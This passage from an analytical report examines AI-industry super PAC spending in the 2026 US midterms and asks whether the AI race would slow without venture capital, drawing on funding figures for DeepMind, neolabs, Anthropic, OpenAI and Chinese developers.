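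Fairshake's results in 2026 illustrate the problem with win rates. It boasted of winning about 92% of its races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost. Counting dollars instead of races gives a better idea of what the money achieved, though it still can't show who would have won without it.

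Spending on safe seats can be worthwhile, because in a one-party district the primary effectively decides who wins. Leading the Future put $27.4 million into primaries, where it thought ads did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It promised $1.5 million for three Republicans in reliably Republican House districts, including Flint's.

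But it often backed candidates who were already ahead. Trump had endorsed two of those three, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. A win by a candidate who had trailed until the ads began would be stronger evidence that the spending helped, particularly if similar candidates without that support lost.

Winners don't always do what their supporters want either. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governor's race, ended up favoring state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, says AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids", and he wants federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who had nearly $600,000 in support, is closer to the group's position.

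The group also supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his California primary on 2 June, two days before he published his draft of the Great American AI Act. The group called him a proven champion, so it probably supported him for views he already held. Its support could still matter by helping to keep him in Congress, but only if he was at risk of losing without it.

### The Democratic wave and public opinion

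All four of the losing candidates named above were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. Democrats gained nine Senate seats and by early December had won 260 House seats, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* (2026). The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* noted. Few donors on the Republican side did well. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

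So Graham's defeat is weak evidence that AI money hurts a candidate. Mississippi's Republican senator also lost, though Trump had won the state by 20 points, and her opponent, Colom, campaigned mainly on health care and the cost of living rather than data centers. A Republican could evidently lose a very safe state that year even if her opponent said little about AI.

Voters had still turned against AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Truthdig's *AI’s No-Good, Very Bad Election* reports that Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and governors' races.

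It is harder to know how many votes this changed. In exit polling, 56% of voters called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their decision. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research had asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Concern grew between the two surveys, but the questions also differed. Someone asked directly about AI may call it a major factor and still care more about rent.

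Much of the anger was about data centers, electricity bills and jobs. A member of Congress could respond by restricting data center construction, without voting for any rule on testing frontier models. The election therefore weakened investors' position on AI in general more clearly than it strengthened the case for the safety laws they oppose.

### Does the money frighten legislators who never become targets?

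The results of a few races might matter little if the spending was mainly meant to influence other politicians. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was partly warning legislators that it would attack anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First was partly promising to support people who led that push. In February, Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher AI rules, told Bloomberg that members of both parties were scared of a repeat of Fairshake's 2024 campaign. David Sacks backed a nonprofit that planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

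This kind of threat costs little because one attack can worry hundreds of people, but a legislator who calculates the risk might not worry much. Suppose 100 members of Congress are thinking of sponsoring an AI safety bill, the super PAC can afford to attack five of them, and an attack cuts a candidate's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Each sponsor has a 5% chance of being attacked, so sponsoring the bill lowers the average member's chance of reelection by only one percentage point. Members who care about the bill would probably accept that risk, but those with little interest in AI might drop it without anyone outside their offices knowing.

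Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on election spending, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that large donors drown out ordinary voters and tend to get the policies they paid for. The best support for this comes from crypto, where Fairshake helped elect dozens of friendly lawmakers in 2024 and Congress then passed the industry's law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. But CNA's *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* reports that Senate Democrats blocked a bigger crypto bill, the Clarity Act, in September 2026, even though Fairshake had plenty of money left to spend against them.

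Fear of AI money doesn't seem to have stopped Congress from proposing AI legislation either. A month after Bores lost, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, and senators of both parties were working on a safety bill too. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. White thinks the crypto groups have lost much of the reputation that made lawmakers afraid of them, and that Leading the Future started with less of a record. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores, and says it will spend again in 2028.

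It may not need to frighten many people. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as the group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election. Democrats will have 56, so even if they all supported an AI safety law, they would need four Republicans. A threat that swayed a few undecided senators could stop the bill, and its effect would barely show up in a list of wins and losses.

To detect this, researchers could compare legislators who face a serious primary opponent with those about to retire, whose reelection no super PAC can threaten. Suppose 30% of each group sponsored AI safety bills before Leading the Future appeared. If the share later fell to 20% among those with opponents and stayed at 30% among those retiring, the threat would be a likely cause. Messages in which aides advised dropping a bill because of the super PAC would be more direct evidence. Finding no difference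 between the groups would not rule out an effect, because voters' growing hostility to AI and Public First's offer of support were pushing vulnerable members toward sponsoring such bills.

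## Whether the race would slow without venture capital

Losing venture capital would slow the race only if nobody else supplied the money, and whether others would depends on how far a company has come. A startup with no sales needs someone willing to risk money on its founders, while a growing company needs billions of dollars for computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now need more than venture firms could raise.

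### New companies

DeepMind's early history is close to a real test of what happens when venture money runs out. Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started the company in London in 2010. Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million. By then Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, owned more than a quarter of the shares, more than any founder held, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

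Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because he found it too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. Hassabis disliked fundraising and sold DeepMind to Google mainly because it could supply enough computing power, although Facebook had offered more money. Under Google, the staff grew from fewer than 100 to more than 500. DeepMind lost £54.3 million in 2015, which Google could easily afford. Losing its main venture investor led DeepMind to join one of the world's richest companies, which probably sped up its research.

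Thiel's first check still mattered, because without it there might have been no DeepMind for Google to buy. Other rich people could have afforded the $2.25 million, and some did invest later. Jaan Tallinn's fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%, according to his comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. But if Hassabis spent a year preparing for one meeting, he probably didn't have many other investors to ask.

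Founders have far more choice now. Researchers have been leaving the big AI companies to start "neolabs", which pursue long-term breakthroughs and often have nothing to sell. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs in two years. They had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. *The rise of the neolab*, by the venture firm Radical Ventures, puts the total at more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years.

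A startup can raise money very quickly. Mirendil, whose chief executive used to help lead a Google DeepMind team, launched in June 2026 with $200 million from a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins. Five months later it raised another $1 billion (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*).

Without venture firms, many neolabs probably wouldn't exist, but it is less clear that the race would be slower. The neolabs' founders might have stayed at OpenAI, Google or Meta and worked on the leading models. Even by Radical's count, all the neolabs together have raised less than Anthropic did in May 2026 alone, so few of them can afford to train a frontier model.

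Nvidia, a chip supplier, has already invested more than venture firms have in Safe Superintelligence, the best-known neolab. It provided $5 billion of the $8 billion the lab has raised, according to Singh's article. Safe Superintelligence expects the investment to let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

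### Growing companies

Venture firms own a small share of Anthropic. Lightspeed, the largest financial investor, owns just over 2%, while Amazon and Google together own about 28.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook*. Spark, Menlo, Lightspeed, Iconiq and Sequoia together own roughly 8% of the outstanding shares.

The two technology companies also invested more. Amazon has put in about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, compared with about $14 billion from the five venture firms. This was already true when Anthropic was young. The rounds that Spark and Menlo led in 2023 and early 2024 raised $1.2 billion in total. Amazon, which first invested in 2023, put in around $8 billion over several installments (Nolan 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions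 riding on Anthropic*).

Amazon and Google would have good reasons to keep investing if venture firms left. They rent computers to Anthropic and sell its Claude models to their own cloud customers. In 2025 they kept about 16% of the revenue from those sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, also sees such investments as hedges, because a technology company whose own models fell behind would still own part of a rival that succeeded.

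A chip supplier with chips to spare can afford to pay more for a startup's shares than a venture firm can. Suppose the supplier invests $5 billion in a startup, which spends it all on the supplier's chips. If the chips cost $2 billion to make, the supplier has in effect paid $2 billion for its stake, while a venture firm would have paid the full $5 billion. The supplier loses this advantage if other customers were waiting to buy the chips, because it then gives up $5 billion in sales.

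OpenAI depends on venture firms even less. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of its $122 billion round in early 2026. Individuals put in about $3 billion, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. That leaves at most $9 billion, or 7% of the round, for Andreessen Horowitz and every other investor, including Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's MGX.

SoftBank could be counted as a venture firm because it invests through its Vision Fund, and counting it would raise the 7%. But SoftBank planned to pay first with loans and then with money raised from its existing assets, according to Verdict's *OpenAI raises $110bn from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank ahead of IPO*. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said the investment would also advance SoftBank's strategy for artificial superintelligence, so replacing venture firms with an investor like him would hardly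 make OpenAI more cautious.

Sovereign funds could fill much of any remaining funding gap. Singapore's GIC has put more money into Anthropic than Lightspeed has, and GIC and the hedge fund Coatue led the $30 billion round in February 2026. Funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi also own Anthropic shares. Many of the pension funds and wealthy families that invest through venture firms could also buy shares without them. Menlo's limited partners bought Anthropic stock through a special-purpose vehicle, and another manager could have made them the same offer.

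These investors can't always replace one another. Google has agreed to hold no more than 15% of Anthropic and is already close to that limit. Competition authorities might also object if Amazon and Google bought most of a rival. A growing AI company would therefore still need some financial investors, but they wouldn't have to be venture firms.

### Anthropic and OpenAI today

Anthropic has outgrown venture capital. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. By October 2026, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year.

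| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $9 billion | Lightspeed's record fundraising over the past year |
| $81 billion | Anthropic's annual revenue at October's rate |
| $98 billion | Two deals to buy chips with borrowed money and rent them to Anthropic |
| $117.6 billion | Stock sold in Anthropic's listing and the private sale alongside it |
| $258.7 billion | All venture investment in AI worldwide in 2025 |
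| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases |

Anthropic's commitments are about three and a half times what venture investors worldwide put into AI in 2025. Hindustan Times reported from the prospectus that one contract, for computers owned by Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Lightspeed's $9 billion would cover less than three months of that. Either side can cancel the contract with 90 days' notice, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, but Anthropic can't cancel most of its other computing deals.

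Lenders have also become important. In the two chip deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt, which reassures lenders. Anthropic can use the chips without selling shares or borrowing the money itself.

OpenAI still needs outside money, but venture firms couldn't keep it going alone. Its November round reportedly raised either $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*) or $15 billion, which would last three or four months at the third quarter's rate of loss. If Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank refused to invest again, OpenAI would have to cut its spending sharply, whatever venture firms did.

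### Developers that don't need venture money

Google never has to persuade investors to fund DeepMind. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini model pushed OpenAI into a "code red" effort to catch up. Meta's planned spending for 2026 is about half of what venture investors put into AI worldwide in 2025. Most of Meta's money comes from advertising, though in October it was also trying to raise as much as $95 billion from outside the company.

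These two companies could keep racing each other. With fewer rivals they might slow down, because each would lose fewer customers by testing a model for longer. But Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, can also sell shares to the public, so even if venture investing stopped completely, at least three well-funded American competitors would remain besides OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chinese developers compete on much less venture money than American ones. AI firms in China received $13.9 billion of venture investment in 2025, according to the OECD, compared with $194 billion in the United States. Anthropic's September funding round alone raised almost as much as all of China's AI firms received that year. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised American investors in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder used the fund's profits to pay for the early work.

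Despite this, the best Chinese models are only four to nine months behind, according to estimates by Mozilla and David Sacks. By either estimate, China would take the lead if American companies stopped for a year and Chinese ones kept their current pace. Chinese developers might slow down, though, because they would have fewer proven American methods to copy, and American limits on chip sales make it harder for them to lead.

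### Beliefs, national security and researchers

Some of the people who started the race wanted things that investors couldn't give them. Hassabis hoped to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did. Musk tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2014 and helped found OpenAI the following year. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he worked on AI despite expecting governments to misuse it, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to *Book review*. Hinton owned DeepMind shares worth about $480,000 at the sale price, but his research on neural networks began decades before anyone could get rich from it.

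These motives explain why people start AI companies better than they explain the companies' size. Data centers are expensive, so a founder driven by curiosity or strong beliefs but without backers would have to work on a much smaller scale or take a job at Google.

National security concerns could keep the race going, though they didn't start it. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI two years before China published the AI plan that alarmed Washington. Mallaby's book includes the view that competition with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition among American companies. The reviewer doubts this, noting that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have signed nuclear treaties.

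The US government can also pressure a company directly. In February 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain because the company limited how the armed forces could use its models. Courts have since issued conflicting rulings. Investors didn't cause the dispute, and it would probably have happened even if Anthropic had never taken venture capital.

Competition for researchers depends more on venture capital. A company that slows down can lose staff to one that doesn't, since ambitious researchers want the newest models and plenty of computing power. Venture firms make it easier to leave by offering to fund researchers' own companies. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Without such offers, a cautious company would have less reason to worry about losing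 staff, but Meta and Google could still tempt them with higher pay.

### Would public shareholders press less hard?

Anthropic's new shareholders have paid for growth that hasn't happened yet. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, four to six times October's annualized rate. Investors at the listing accepted a valuation more than 50% higher than May's. They could lose money even if Anthropic grows quickly, if that growth is slower than they expected.

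Anthropic's founders control the votes, but they still have reasons to care if public shareholders sell. When the share price falls, the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, and employees whose options have lost value are easier for rivals to hire.

But investors in a very valuable company should be less willing to gamble with its survival. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of multiplying a company's value by 20 and a 90% chance of destroying it. The value doubles on average, so a venture fund with stakes in 20 startups would probably want all of them to try such a plan. But a twentyfold rise would make Anthropic worth $30 trillion, roughly a year's output of the US economy. If its shareholders thought its value could rise fivefold at most, the same plan would lose half their money on average, and they would reject it.

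Anthropic encourages investors to hope for more. In its prospectus, the company values the world's knowledge work at $40 trillion in 2025 and suggests that this is the size of its opportunity.

Many public shareholders also own Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, often through index funds that buy nearly every large company, so they have less reason than Spark or Menlo to want Anthropic to win regardless of the consequences. The market's reactions so far have been mixed. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay to its next model, and Meta's fell when it planned to spend more on AI. However, public shareholders have limited liability, just as venture investors do, so neither a low tolerance for ruin nor a stake in every rival would make them pay for harm to outsiders.

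### What the race would lose

Google had the money to release a chatbot like ChatGPT before OpenAI did. AI companies were generally cautious about releasing new models until late 2022, when OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch a similar chatbot. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT.

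This is strong evidence that a new competitor can make a rich company move faster. If nobody had funded OpenAI, Google might have waited longer to release its best models. But venture firms supplied only part of OpenAI's early money. Donors paid for its first years, and Microsoft eventually committed about 260 times as much as Vinod Khosla had invested in 2019. ChatGPT would probably have appeared without venture capital, though perhaps later.

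The next competitor may depend on venture firms more than OpenAI did. Amazon and Google wait for some startups to prove themselves before investing billions. A neolab with a better method could set off another rush. Venture firms are willing to fund dozens of these labs because one big success can pay for all the failures. A large company has less reason to fund them, particularly if a successful lab would compete with its products.

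Venture firms also help set the valuations that others use. A price from investors who mainly want a return is more convincing than one from a supplier that also expects to sell chips. Sequoia and three other investment firms led Anthropic's May round, which more than doubled its valuation. Higher valuations can make large technology companies that own stakes in AI companies look more profitable. Amazon reported $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because the February round had raised the value of its stake.

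Those gains could encourage Amazon to invest more, and a high valuation lets an AI company raise the same money while giving up fewer shares. But other investors can also set prices. GIC and Coatue led the February round, and anyone can now look up Anthropic's share price. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, and PitchBook expects investors to use Anthropic's profit margins to value OpenAI when it lists.

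Venture investors would be hardest to replace in politics. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave about two-thirds of the money that Leading the Future's main committee received, and Sacks helped persuade Trump to drop a longer review of new models. Google, Meta and OpenAI have their own lobbyists, but they don't always want the same things. OpenAI has sought state regulations, and Altman has said he would welcome a federal law. If venture investors left politics, Meta and Musk would still oppose many of the same rules, but Congress might find it easier to pass a safety law that the leading AI companies had already said they could accept.
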